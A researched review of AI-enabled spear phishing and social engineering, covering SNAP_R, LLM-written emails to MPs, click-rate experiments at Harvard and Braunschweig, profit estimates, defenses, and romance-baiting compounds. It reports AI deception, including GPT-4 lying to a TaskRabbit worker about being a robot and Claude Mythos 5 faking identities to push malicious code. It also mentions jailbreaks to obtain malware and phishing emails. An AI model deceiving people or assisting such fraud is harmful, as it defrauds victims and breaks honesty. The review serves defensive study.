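# AI-enabled spear phishing and social engineering at scale

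## What spear phishing is, and two early attempts to automate it: SNAP_R and Hazell

Phishing is fraud in which the attacker poses as someone the victim has reason to trust and asks for a password, a payment or a click on a link. It is a form of social engineering, which means deceiving people into handing over money, access or information rather than breaking into their computers. Other forms include phone calls to families using voice cloning (synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person from a recording of them) and romance-baiting, also called pig-butchering, in which gangs build an online relationship with a victim over weeks and then steer them into a fake investment.

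In spear phishing, an attacker uses facts about one person to write a fraudulent message for them, whereas generic phishing sends the same message to many people. Each spear phishing message used to take a skilled person's time, but language models (AI systems trained to produce text, such as GPT-4 or Claude) can now do much of that work.

A spear phishing attack has five stages. The attacker first chooses targets, then does reconnaissance, which means collecting public information about each target. The attacker summarizes this information in a target profile and bases the message on it. The third stage is writing the message and its pretext, the invented identity and reason for contact that make the request believable. If the message works, the recipient clicks, which is the fourth stage. The last stage is conversion, where the click leads to money or access, for example because the victim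 types a password into a fake login page. Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* lists one more step at the end, in which attackers check which emails worked and improve the next batch.

Most of the work in spear phishing is researching targets and writing messages. Computerworld reported in 2016 that a single spear phishing email takes five to ten minutes to write, and a well-researched one can take much longer. At ten minutes each, one person can write 48 emails in an eight-hour day and get 24 clicks if half the recipients click. A generic campaign that reaches 10,000 people gets 500 clicks if 5% of them click. The spear phisher comes out ahead only if each click is worth about twenty times as much as a click from the generic campaign.

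Herley (2010) argued in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* that an attacker who spends effort on each user reaches far fewer people than one who doesn't, so the targets have to be worth far more than average. Few people are. By Herley's figure, fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. Everyone else escapes most targeted attacks, even when they neglect basic precautions, because attacking them isn't profitable. That protection disappears if the cost of tailoring a message falls to nearly nothing.

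Researchers usually measure success by click rate, the share of recipients who click the link in a message. The attacker also needs a decent conversion rate, the share of clicks that end in money or access, and an experiment with harmless links can't measure that.

Some of the better data on what happens after the click come from real crime. In *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion*, Bursztein, Benko and colleagues (2014) analyzed the logs of 100 Google Forms that criminals had used as phishing pages. On average, 13.7% of visitors filled in the form, with rates ranging from 3% to 45% across pages. At that average rate, if 100 out of 1,000 recipients click, perhaps 14 give up a password. Even then the attacker may gain nothing. Hijackers spent an average of three minutes judging what a stolen account was worth, and they abandoned some accounts.

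Combining figures from different campaigns is also risky. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest et al., 2020) cites earlier research that put the click rate of large-scale phishing at 5 to 8%, and other research that put the chance of a targeted user handing over credentials at 9%. People have to click a link before they can give up a password through it, so the two figures presumably describe different groups of people.

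### SNAP_R

John Seymour and Philip Tully, data scientists at the security company ZeroFOX, presented SNAP_R (Social Network Automated Phishing with Reconnaissance) at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas in August 2016. In *Weaponizing data science for social engineering*, they called it the first program to automate a spear phishing campaign on Twitter from end to end. According to Computerworld, they wrote it in about two months and built a defect into the public release to hinder misuse.

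SNAP_R began by choosing targets, because spamming everyone would soon have got its accounts shut down. Seymour and Tully described each user by features such as follower count, number of posts, account age and how many default settings the user had changed (*Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media*, 2018). A standard algorithm called k-means then split the users into three groups, placing each user in the group whose average they most resembled. The tool targeted the group of active, long-standing accounts with many followers and profiles that mentioned company names or titles like "CEO".

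Seymour and Tully checked the grouping with the silhouette score. For a single user, this is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the average distance to the other members of the user's own group and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The average over all users was 0.71 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the groups were fairly distinct. The score doesn't measure whether people in the chosen group click more than others, and Seymour and Tully published no click rate for anyone outside that group.

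SNAP_R's reconnaissance was crude. The tool counted the words in a target's posts, threw out common ones such as prepositions, and took the most frequent remaining word as the topic for its tweet. More elaborate ways of choosing a topic did no better. The tool also counted the target's posts by hour of the day and scheduled its tweet for a random minute in the busiest hour.

SNAP_R could write the tweet in either of two ways. A Markov model picks each word by looking only at the word before it:

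P(next word | current word) = (times the pair occurs in the training text) / (times the current word occurs)

If the target followed "my" with "dog" half the time, the model does the same. It considers only the previous word, so the output often drifts into nonsense. But it trains in seconds on the target's recent posts, picks up their vocabulary, and works in any language. It does badly with people who post little, and it can mention an event that ended months ago.

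The alternative was a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type of recurrent neural network. An LSTM carries information forward from earlier words, so each new word can depend on the whole sentence so far. Seymour and Tully trained theirs once, on more than two million tweets along with Reddit posts and examples of spear phishing, and then gave it the target's topic to start from. According to the slides for the talk, also titled *Weaponizing Data Science for Social Engineering*, training took five and a half days on a rented machine costing 65 cents an hour, or about $86 in total. The LSTM wrote better English than the Markov model, but the only details about the target in its tweets were a username and one topic, which only just meets the definition of spear phishing.

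In the main test, Seymour and Tully sent 90 tweets to people who had used the hashtag #cat, with links that led harmlessly to Google, and waited two days. Clicks were hard to count because all the links had received visits, some of them from web crawlers that open links automatically, including Twitter's own, which check for malicious sites. Twenty-seven visits, or 30%, had come through Twitter's web application, and Seymour and Tully took these to be real people. Another 36% came from countries where they thought such crawlers unlikely, so these visitors were probably human too. They therefore reported a click rate of 30 to 66%. That range doesn't include sampling error, which for 90 tweets is nine or ten percentage points either way on the lower figure.

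The test also had no comparison group that received a generic tweet. The tool picked people it rated as promising, on a platform where links from strangers were normal, and timed its tweets to reach them. Any of these factors could account for much of the result, so the test can't measure uplift, meaning how much more an attacker achieves with AI than with non-AI tools.

A second test compared SNAP_R with a human for two hours, with the tool's timed posting switched off. SNAP_R reached 819 people and got at most 275 clicks, a rate of 34%. The human got 49 clicks, but the sources disagree on the number of targets. The 2018 paper gives 129, which would put the human's click rate at 38%, above the tool's, while the slides give about 200, which would put it at about 25%, below the tool's. SNAP_R reached far more people in either case. But the human was pasting ready-made messages to different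 hashtags, which is closer to generic phishing, so the test doesn't show how SNAP_R would compare with someone who researched each target. Seymour and Tully also found that the click rate dropped drastically without the timed posting, so part of the tool's success came from when it posted rather than what it wrote.

The press reported a different comparison with skilled humans. Computerworld gave manual spear phishing a click rate of 40 to 45%, against about 33% for SNAP_R, and in MIT Technology Review's *This AI Will Craft Tweets That You’ll Never Know Are Spam* (2016) Seymour called the tool "almost as accurate" as handcrafted messages. The white paper takes its figure of 45% from the Google study by Bursztein and colleagues, where it is the share of visitors who filled in the form on the most successful of the 100 phishing pages. It is therefore neither a click rate nor a measure of spear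 phishing. The 2018 paper cites the study's average instead. The claim that SNAP_R nearly matched human spear phishers therefore has no real support, though it may still have been true.

What the tool did show is that a weak text generator could get clicks if it worked in the right place. Tweets at the time had a limit of 140 characters, which left little room for mistakes, and Twitter users were used to broken English and to hearing from strangers. Almost everyone shortened their links to save space, so a link that hid its destination raised no suspicion. Some targets even replied that the link was broken and asked for it again, according to MIT Technology Review. Email was much less forgiving. Seymour and Tully mention an earlier project, Honey-Phish, which used a Markov model to write emails to phishers in the hope that they would click. Only 2 of the 41 emails got a response, and the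 English was noticeably off. (Phishers may also be a suspicious audience.)

Mike Murray of the security company Lookout made the same point about SNAP_R to MIT Technology Review. Google's email software could suggest only one-sentence replies, and Murray doubted that an attacker could generate a really good phishing email if Google couldn't do better than that.

### Hazell's emails for members of Parliament

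By 2023 that objection no longer held. In *Large Language Models Can Be Used To Effectively Scale Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Hazell (2023) used OpenAI's models to write a different spear phishing email for each of more than 600 British members of Parliament. Hazell was a master's student at Oxford and a research assistant at the Centre for the Governance of AI. He collected background facts on the MPs from Wikipedia. A language model can turn unstructured text like this into a short biography of the target, then write an email that fits it.

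Each email took 14 seconds on average to generate and cost a fraction of a cent. At that rate, generating 600 emails one after another would take about two hours and twenty minutes and cost less than six dollars. A person who spent five to ten minutes on each would need 50 to 100 hours. The paper's abstract mentions both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the fraction of a cent applies to GPT-3.5, the model Hazell names in his own summary of the project. An email from GPT-4 cost a few cents, which is still cheap.

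Hazell never sent the emails, as Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) point out in their review of earlier work in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. Hazell's paper therefore has no click rate, and we don't know whether an MP, or the assistant who opens the MP's mail, would have clicked. The paper measures cost and speed, and includes example emails so that readers can judge how plausible they are.

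Hazell seems to have become more cautious about what he had shown. In the abstract of the paper's second version, he wrote that advanced language models make criminals more efficient at both reconnaissance and writing, and he presented the realism of the emails as a finding. In the third version, he wrote only that the models are "capable of assisting with the email generation phase" and that the results "provide some evidence" that the messages are realistic and cheap. He kept the cost of a fraction of a cent. The later wording fits the evidence better. MPs are also an unusually easy case for reconnaissance because, unlike most people, they have Wikipedia articles.

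Hazell had no formal background in cybersecurity and completed the main steps in a few hours, which he took as a sign that attackers with little expertise could do the same. This evidence is limited, since it is one case and he worked at a research institute that studies AI. He still had to choose the targets, gather the source text and design the instructions. A real attacker would also have to get the emails past spam filters and make money from the clicks. Hazell got GPT-4 to write basic malware despite its safeguards, but he didn't regard it as sophisticated.

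He proposed two remedies. One is structured access, in which a company keeps its models on its own servers and lets people use them only through an interface it controls. The company can then watch for misuse, ban offenders and help the police trace a fraudulent email to the account that produced it. It could also have a small model rate each request for risk and send the doubtful ones to a stronger model to check.

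A request for a spear phishing email looks much like a request for a marketing email, as Hazell acknowledged. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions. Rules strict enough to block the fraud would therefore also block a lot of honest correspondence. Structured access also does nothing about models that anyone can download, though Hazell thought structured access was still worthwhile as long as those models lagged well behind the best ones. When Czybik and colleagues later sent spear phishing emails to university staff, they wrote them with downloadable models on their own machines, where no provider could monitor the requests.

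Hazell's other remedy is to use language models to protect recipients. A model could check incoming mail for web addresses that imitate familiar ones and for changes in a contact's usual writing style. This looks more promising than screening requests, because the recipient's mail system has information that the text of the email doesn't contain, such as the sender's address and whether that person has written before. It helps less when the attacker poses as a stranger writing for the first time, since there is no earlier mail to compare.

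It is still unclear how often such a filter would flag legitimate email. In a test by Heiding and colleagues, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97.25% accuracy on 381 emails and raised no false alarms, but only 18 of those emails were legitimate. A filter that wrongly flagged one in twenty legitimate emails would still have about a 40% chance of making no mistakes on 18 of them. At that rate, someone who receives a hundred legitimate emails a day would have about five flagged.

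## Can a language model match a human expert? The Harvard and Braunschweig experiments

Hazell's emails were cheap to generate, but he didn't send them to anyone. To learn whether a model's emails work as well as a skilled person's, researchers have to send both kinds to real people and count the clicks. A team led by Fred Heiding of the Harvard Kennedy School did this and found almost no difference. A German team did the same at a university in Braunschweig, and the human writer got more than twice as many clicks per email as the models.

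### The Harvard experiment

*Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (Heiding et al., 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which the researchers emailed 112 people. Emails written by GPT-4 alone got click rates of 30 to 44%, compared with 69 to 79% for emails the researchers wrote by hand using a set of persuasion rules called the V-Triad. Emails that combined the two methods got 43 to 81%, and a generic control email got 19 to 28%.

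Heiding and colleagues then ran a second experiment with newer models, and posted the results as a preprint in 2024 and published them in a journal in 2026. They recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offered each a $5 gift card, and told them to expect "targeted marketing emails". They split the recruits at random into four groups. In the control group, which got a lightly edited spam email about a research workshop, 12% clicked. The click rate was 54% for both an email by human experts and fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a human had checked.

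For the automated emails, GPT-4o searched the web for each person, usually stopping after two to five sources, and compiled a profile that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used to write the email. The profiles were accurate and detailed enough in 88% of cases, described the right person but contained little information in 8%, and described the wrong person in 4%. Each email cost about four cents. Two of the researchers did the same work by hand for four targets and took an average of 34 minutes per target, mostly on reconnaissance.

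The human checks made little difference. The checkers corrected the reconnaissance for 8% of the emails and the text of 48%, but most of the text edits changed only a word or two.

A real attacker would probably get less than 88%, because the recruits had stated their affiliation and field of work when they signed up, which made them easy to find. Maroni (2026), in *Artificial Scams*, built a similar system on Gemini 2.5 Flash that started with only an email address. It found the right name only about half the time when tested on people with personal websites or blogs.

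The claim that AI matched human experts is weaker than it looks. The percentages work out to 13 clicks from 24 people for the expert email and 14 from 26 for the automated ones. With groups that small, the true difference could be as large as 28 percentage points in either direction. The automated emails' advantage over the control email, which got 3 clicks from 26 people, is much too large to be due to chance.

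The expert email was also closer to generic phishing than to spear phishing, because nobody had researched the individual recipients. Heiding and colleagues wrote it themselves and sent everyone in the expert group the same invitation to join a research project broad enough to suit any field. They call the email "semi-personalized", and it was a good one for university people. The researchers timed themselves doing real spear phishing by hand, but the expert group never received emails of that kind.

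A formatting mistake also makes the comparison less reliable. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link extended past the intended words to cover the rest of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked (73%), compared with 5 of the other 13 (38%). If the mistake attracted clicks, the AI emails really did better than the expert email. The difference may also have been luck, and 13 people are too few to tell.

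### The Braunschweig experiment

Czybik and colleagues ran a much larger test, presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. They emailed 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig as part of its regular phishing training. The employees were told a week beforehand that a phishing exercise was coming, but not when.

The researchers searched the web for each email address and found public information on 4,010 people. Most of them got AI spear phishing emails. The models were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and they read only the first five search results for each person. Each email took about 45 seconds and cost three cents.

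A senior researcher with experience in phishing wrote to another 100 people, chosen at random from the same 4,010. The researcher had the same information and sender identities as the models, with five minutes to research each target and two to write the email. Everyone else got one of two generic emails, one written by a human and the other by GPT-4o.

| Type of email | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Clicks per delivered email |
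|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI spear phishing | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Human spear phishing | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| AI generic phishing | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Human generic phishing | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues report 10.0% for AI spear phishing because they divided by emails sent, but they divided by emails delivered for the other three rates. The inconsistency makes little difference to the results. The human's lead is much larger than chance would explain, although it reflects the skill of a single writer.

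Their other main claim, that AI spear phishing "almost triples" the click rate of generic phishing, is less well supported. Most of the people who got generic emails had no public information, and they may differ from the others in other ways. For instance, more of their emails bounced, and some of their accounts may have been inactive. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information, which allows a fairer comparison. In that group, the AI generic email got 18 clicks from 264 delivered emails (6.8%), and the human one got 14 from 283 (4.9%). The click rate for AI spear phishing was about 1.5 times the first figure and 2.1 times the second, so personalization still helped, but by much less than a factor of three.

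BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, puts the gain over generic phishing at "three times" in one part of its press release, *AI Goes Phishing*, and at 2.4 times in another. In the paper, 2.4 is the factor by which the human outperformed the AI in spear phishing.

More information about a target didn't make the emails more effective. Czybik and colleagues divided the people who got AI spear phishing emails into three groups by the length of their target profiles. The click rate was 12.7% for the shortest profiles, 12.1% for the middle group and 6.3% for the longest. People with long profiles clicked on generic emails about 5.5% of the time, so personalization barely raised their click rate.

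Czybik and colleagues think the models handled long profiles badly. A model repeated the facts in the email when it had only a few, but when it had many it paraphrased, dropped specific details and strayed from what the person actually did. Their measurements fit this explanation, but the differences are small. The median email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a short one. Another possibility is that people with more information about them online are more senior and get too many conference invitations to be tempted by another.

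Other research suggests that the quality of the details matters more than the number. In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 American workers rated emails that GPT-4o wrote using increasing amounts of information about their jobs. With each extra level of detail, the odds that workers said they would click rose by 28%. But the workers had supplied the facts themselves, so most were right, and wrong or vague details made them suspicious. They also knew the emails were fake, so their answers are a poor guide to how they would respond to emails in their own inbox. In *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a Utrecht University thesis based on a phishing exercise at a company, emails tailored to the organization had a higher conversion rate than emails tailored to the individual.

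### Why the two experiments disagree about humans

The main reason is that the humans did different jobs. In Braunschweig the human wrote a separate email for each target, while in the Harvard experiment one email had to work for everybody.

The experiments also differed in their models and instructions. Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among the best models available in 2024, and put a lot of effort into its instructions, including which persuasion techniques to use. Czybik and colleagues deliberately used small models and simple instructions. When they tried ChatGPT on a few volunteers, it produced clearly better target profiles than the small models did.

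Click rates were much higher overall in the Harvard experiment because its participants had signed up to receive emails, whereas the Braunschweig staff had just been warned about phishing. This difference shouldn't favor the human over the AI, though, since everyone within each experiment was treated the same way.

Neither team compared a strong model with a person who tailored every email, a comparison that would settle the question. In the Braunschweig experiment, small models lost to a competent human in a hurry, but the best models of the time might not have. All the models in both experiments were far weaker than those of late 2026, and current models would probably do better than 10% in the same test.

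The trials of somewhat newer models don't answer the question either, because they didn't include spear phishing emails written by humans. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails based on shared templates to 108 older volunteers, 12 of whom clicked. Maroni's system got substantially more clicks from 28 students than a generic email got from another 28, but the two groups came from different courses.

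### What the clicks are worth

An attacker may not need to match a human expert if the emails are cheap enough. Heiding and colleagues estimated the profit from an hour of phishing with a simple model:

hourly profit = (60 / t)(m · p · q − C) − w

Here t is the number of minutes of human time per email, m is the money from a successful attack, p is the click rate, q is the conversion rate, C is the cost of sending one email, and w is the hourly wage the phisher gives up by not doing an ordinary job. For fully automated emails they used t = 1, m = $136, p = 0.538, q = 0.0235, C = $0.05 and the average American wage of $34.55:

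60 × (136 × 0.538 × 0.0235 − 0.05) − 34.55 ≈ $66

The result depends heavily on the click rate. Heiding and colleagues didn't try the model with a rate as low as Braunschweig's, but putting in p = 0.10 and leaving everything else alone gives:

60 × (136 × 0.10 × 0.0235 − 0.05) − 34.55 ≈ −$18

An American phisher would then do better with a regular job. Someone earning the global average wage, which the paper puts at $2.25 an hour, would still come out about $14 an hour ahead. The result depends just as much on the assumption that each email takes a minute of human time. At a 10% click rate, each email brings in about 27 cents after costs, so the American phisher would also profit if each email took less than 28 seconds of attention. A fully automated system might well need less.

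By the same formula, worse emails can earn more if they take less time to produce. With seven minutes per email, a 24.2% click rate and a sending cost of one cent, the Braunschweig researcher's emails would bring in about $6.50 an hour before wages. The AI emails would bring in about $16 an hour, even if each took a full minute.

Heiding and colleagues' own comparison with humans is less convincing. They counted 30 minutes of work for every expert email, although they wrote that email once and sent it to the whole group. Spreading the 30 minutes over the 24 recipients changes the expert's result from a loss of $31 an hour to a profit of about $48 an hour. They also counted 15 minutes for each copy of the control email, which makes generic phishing look unprofitable even though criminals do a lot of it. Their claim that AI makes large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable is therefore probably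 too high.

The least certain number in the model is q, the share of clicks on a phishing link that lead to money. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of it, so they used the median conversion rate from legitimate marketing. Marketing rates range from 0.6% to 7.9% depending on the industry, and at 0.6% even the automated emails with a 54% click rate lose $11 an hour at American wages. The model also leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money, which they acknowledge probably makes phishing look more profitable than it is.

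Heiding and colleagues estimate that building the system also takes 260 hours of an engineer's time, or about $16,000. At the global average wage and the medium conversion rate, an attacker would have to email roughly 9,900 people to recover that cost. With a 10% click rate, the number rises to about 69,000, which is too many for an attack on a single university but feasible for a criminal group that reuses the tool.

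### Defenses

Ordinary email filters did badly against these messages. Czybik and colleagues had the university exempt their server from filtering to ensure delivery. When they tested the emails against the university's commercial filter, it flagged 1 of 3,949. The Harvard emails had no exemption, and no filter blocked any of the AI-written ones. Filters can still catch a campaign once there is a pattern to detect, such as recurring sender names, but some people will have clicked by then.

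Language models may be better at detecting phishing. In Heiding and colleagues' test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed only a few phishing emails, all of them ordinary ones rather than ones written by AI or human experts. GPT-4o did much worse, catching only 15% of the AI-written emails sent to the recruits and wrongly flagging two of the 18 legitimate emails.

How well a model detects phishing also depends on its instructions, so a company could buy a good model and still filter email poorly. Models caught more phishing when Heiding and colleagues asked whether an email was suspicious than when they asked what its purpose was. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that models handling email on their own failed more than 97% of the time under instructions designed to expose their weaknesses.

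Cost is less of an obstacle. Heiding and colleagues estimated that screening 1,000 emails with a 2025 model costs $3 to $9. Assuming the lowest conversion rate, screening breaks even when phishing makes up 0.7% to 2.6% of all email, depending on the model. They put the actual share at roughly 1%. But they didn't count the cost of losing legitimate emails, which would be the bigger worry for many companies.

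Training staff seems to help very little. In a randomized experiment, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of a large health-care organization (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*). Employees who had recently completed the annual security course were no less likely to fall for the emails. Witts, in *Phishing Training Falls Short*, puts the overall reduction from training at 1.7%. According to SC Media UK's *Research*, 56% of the staff clicked at least once during the eight months.

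Czybik and colleagues also suggest publishing fewer personal details about staff. Their results give only limited support for this, since the people with the least information online were twice as likely to click as those with the most. Removing someone from the web entirely would stop this kind of attack, but universities can't do that for their staff, and trimming a long profile to a short one might make the emails more convincing.

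Since someone will always click, Czybik and colleagues put more weight on limiting what the attacker gains. If logging in requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from the employee's phone, a stolen password isn't enough. An organization can also give each account access only to what its owner needs and divide its network into parts, so that an attacker who gets into one account can't easily reach the rest. These measures work equally well whether a person or a model wrote the email.

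## Deception in conversation: GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker, and romance scams

The click-rate experiments ended once the recipient had clicked on an email or ignored it. A conversation is harder for an attacker. The other person can raise doubts the attacker didn't foresee, and each reply has to fit both the pretext and everything the attacker has already said. Someone who claimed on Monday to live alone can't mention a husband on Thursday. An attacker who wants a person's savings usually has to gain their trust first, which can take weeks.

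All this takes a scammer far more time than writing an email, so a language model that could do it would save far more labor. The best-known evidence that a model can overcome someone's doubts in conversation is a single exchange with GPT-4.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested an early version of GPT-4 for OpenAI. Its evaluation team, ARC Evals, which later became the separate organization METR, published a transcript of the TaskRabbit episode as *The TaskRabbit example*. ARC gave the model the overall goal of "autonomous replication and adaptation", which *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) defines as a model acquiring resources, copying itself and adapting to new challenges.

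GPT-4's immediate task was to get an account with 2Captcha, a company that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. CAPTCHAs are puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software, and many websites use them to keep out bots. Opening a 2Captcha account requires solving one. ARC told GPT-4 that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs because it couldn't process images, and that it should hire a human to open the account and share the login. ARC also gave it an account on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs, along with the fake name Mary Brown and a debit card with a $250 balance.

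GPT-4 could not use a website by itself, so it wrote commands such as "click on Log in", and a researcher carried them out in a browser and described the resulting page in text. GPT-4 posted a job offering $20, stated openly that it involved solving a CAPTCHA, and picked a worker from the list. The worker asked only which email address to use, and about 15 minutes after saying hello, he reported that the account was ready.

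GPT-4 then tried to log in and met another CAPTCHA. It proposed handing the puzzle to another copy of itself, which would have been no better at it. The researcher replaced this step with a new one, pointing out that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 went back to the chat, asked for help and sent a screenshot, and the worker solved the puzzle.

The site then presented yet another CAPTCHA. This time the worker asked, with a laughing emoji, whether he was dealing with a robot that couldn't solve it. GPT-4 first wrote out its reasoning, including the line "I should not reveal that I am a robot", and decided to make up an excuse. It told the worker that it was a person with a vision impairment. He sent the answer within five minutes and received a five-star review and a 10% tip. The CAPTCHA had timed out by the time GPT-4 entered his answer. The researcher didn't want to bother the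 worker again and stopped the test, so GPT-4 never got into the account.

People therefore set the goal, came up with the plan to hire someone, provided the money and the false name, and operated the browser. They also gave GPT-4 the hint, without which it might never have gone back to the worker and been asked the question. GPT-4 wrote the job posting and the messages, and it came up with the lie. The published transcript contains no instruction to deny being an AI. However, ARC withheld the exact wording of its instructions, and GPT-4 had been told to use the name Mary Brown, so it already had a false identity to maintain.

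OpenAI told a shorter version in GPT-4's system card, the document it published about the model's abilities and risks. In the passage Vice quoted, the worker asks his question, and GPT-4 reasons that it should hide what it is and gives its excuse. The passage ends, "The human then provides the results." That sentence is accurate, but a reader would assume the results were useful. The system card also left out the prompts and the human interventions, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). The historian Yuval Noah Harari went further in 2024, telling a television audience that GPT-4, having failed at a CAPTCHA, turned to TaskRabbit and hired someone, as if this had been its own idea.

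According to the blog post *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objected that GPT-4 had received massive human support. ARC Evals explained that it had let people help the model when it got stuck for reasons that seemed "relatively trivial", because it wanted to explore abilities just beyond the reach of current models. In its later tests, people stepped in only to get around a model's refusals.

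This is a reasonable defense of the browser, since a tool that clicks on links is ordinary software and ARC built one soon afterwards. It is a weaker defense of the hint, because GPT-4 was supposed to realize for itself that the worker could help again, and its own idea was a dead end. Mitchell's criticism is right about how independently GPT-4 acted, but it doesn't apply to the lie.

Quanta Magazine goes further and argues that the lie is unremarkable. The internet is full of complaints about CAPTCHAs from people with poor sight, so a vision impairment is a statistically likely reason for Mary Brown to need help. That may well explain the excuse, but its origin hardly matters for social engineering, because the target sees the same plausible answer regardless of how the model produced it.

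A better reason for caution is that the lie didn't have to achieve much. The worker was being paid, he had already solved one CAPTCHA without asking why, and his question was half a joke. He might have carried on if GPT-4 had told him the truth. Any human fraudster could have invented the same excuse, so the episode doesn't measure uplift either. In a passage quoted in Route Fifty's *ChatGPT Could Make Phishing More Sophisticated*, OpenAI described GPT-4 as "not a ready-made upgrade to current social engineering capabilities" because it struggled to list targets and use recent information. It did draft realistic messages when given background on the target.

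AI agents no longer need much of the help that GPT-4 needed. *HLL* (2026) tested agents on ten kinds of interactive CAPTCHA. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a high overall success rate but made some mistakes on two kinds.

Newer models have also tried to deceive people without being prompted to. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project. It created several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code, and The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* adds that it timed their endorsements to look independent. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

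### How romance-baiting compounds work

Unlike the previous two cases, romance-baiting requires keeping someone's trust for longer than a few days. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency over four years through accounts linked to such scams. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked inside the operations, most of them low-level scammers who had survived trafficking.

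The gangs run the scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. Many of the workers came for what they thought was an ordinary job and now face violence if they miss their quotas. The work has three stages, which Gressel and colleagues call hook, line and sinker. In the hook, workers message large numbers of strangers, find out about their jobs, families and investments, and drop anyone who seems poor or skeptical. In the line, they chat with the remaining targets every day for weeks or months, following a playbook and keeping up an invented life story. Once a victim trusts them, the workers must hand the conversation to a senior specialist, who carries out the sinker by persuading the victim to put money into a fake investment platform. The platform shows large profits and often pays out a little at first. When the victim tries to withdraw more, the scammers invent fees and errors.

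In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the hook and line stages. The paper's abstract presents this as the share of "scam labor" in general, though it describes only that division. There is better evidence that scam operations generally split the work into stages, since 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic handovers between them. Most of the labor goes into scripted text chat, the part a language model could most easily take over.

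From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed in this period said workers used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in a victim's messages to get a draft reply, and used it to make their own drafts sound like an upper-class professional's and to translate into languages they didn't speak. Managers told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. Less commonly, gangs were using models to vary the opening messages, or testing whether AI-written replies let one worker handle more victims at once.

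No insider reported a scam that ran without people, or even a fully automated line stage. The main obstacle they named was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model through its programming interface. An AI-written email costs a few cents at most, but a chat that lasts for weeks needs hundreds of replies, and the model has to reread the backstory and recent messages for each one. Gressel and colleagues expect automation to spread as prices fall, partly because software is harder for the police to raid than a compound. They call full automation inevitable in one place. Elsewhere, in a forecast that fits what the insiders said, they expect people to keep handling the sinker, since gangs don't want to risk losing weeks of work to a mistake at the end.

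### A week of chatting with a person and a model

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a language model could carry out the line stage. They recruited volunteers, mostly from a university community, for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Thirty-two people started and 22 finished. For seven days, each participant chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. Participants believed both partners were human, but one was a language model.

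The model was mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4o writing summaries. On its own, it would have been recognizable as an AI because it answered instantly in long, flawless paragraphs and never wrote first. The researchers therefore built software that kept notes on earlier days, made the model's timing and style more human, and restarted the conversation after a long silence. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. The human and AI partners had similar personas and followed an agenda based on real scam playbooks, but kept the conversation platonic.

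After the week, participants rated their trust in each partner on standard questionnaires. The model scored higher overall (p = 0.007). If people trusted both partners equally, a difference this large would occur by chance about seven times in a thousand. The gap was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004). The model's lead on reliability, such as whether the partner would keep a promise, was small enough to be chance (p = 0.076).

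Participants also sent 70 to 80% of their messages to the model. Several praised it as a good listener, and one called the chats "almost addictive". Its mistakes did little damage. It forgot a participant's name and introduced itself a second time, but participants accepted its apology for being forgetful. The model may not need to be perfectly consistent, because people forget things too.

Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. But guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so participants must have noticed real differences, even if they had explained them away during the week. However, choosing between two partners is easier than judging a single stranger, as a real victim would have to do.

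The comparison also depends on how skilled and motivated the human partners were. They chatted as part of their regular jobs, whereas a scam worker has months of practice and may be beaten for failing. The researchers acknowledge that real scammers would probably do better. But a scam worker handles dozens of conversations at once, while a model can give every victim the same attention.

### From installing an app to losing savings

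On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About ten people (46%) installed it when the model asked, and about four (18%) did when the human asked.

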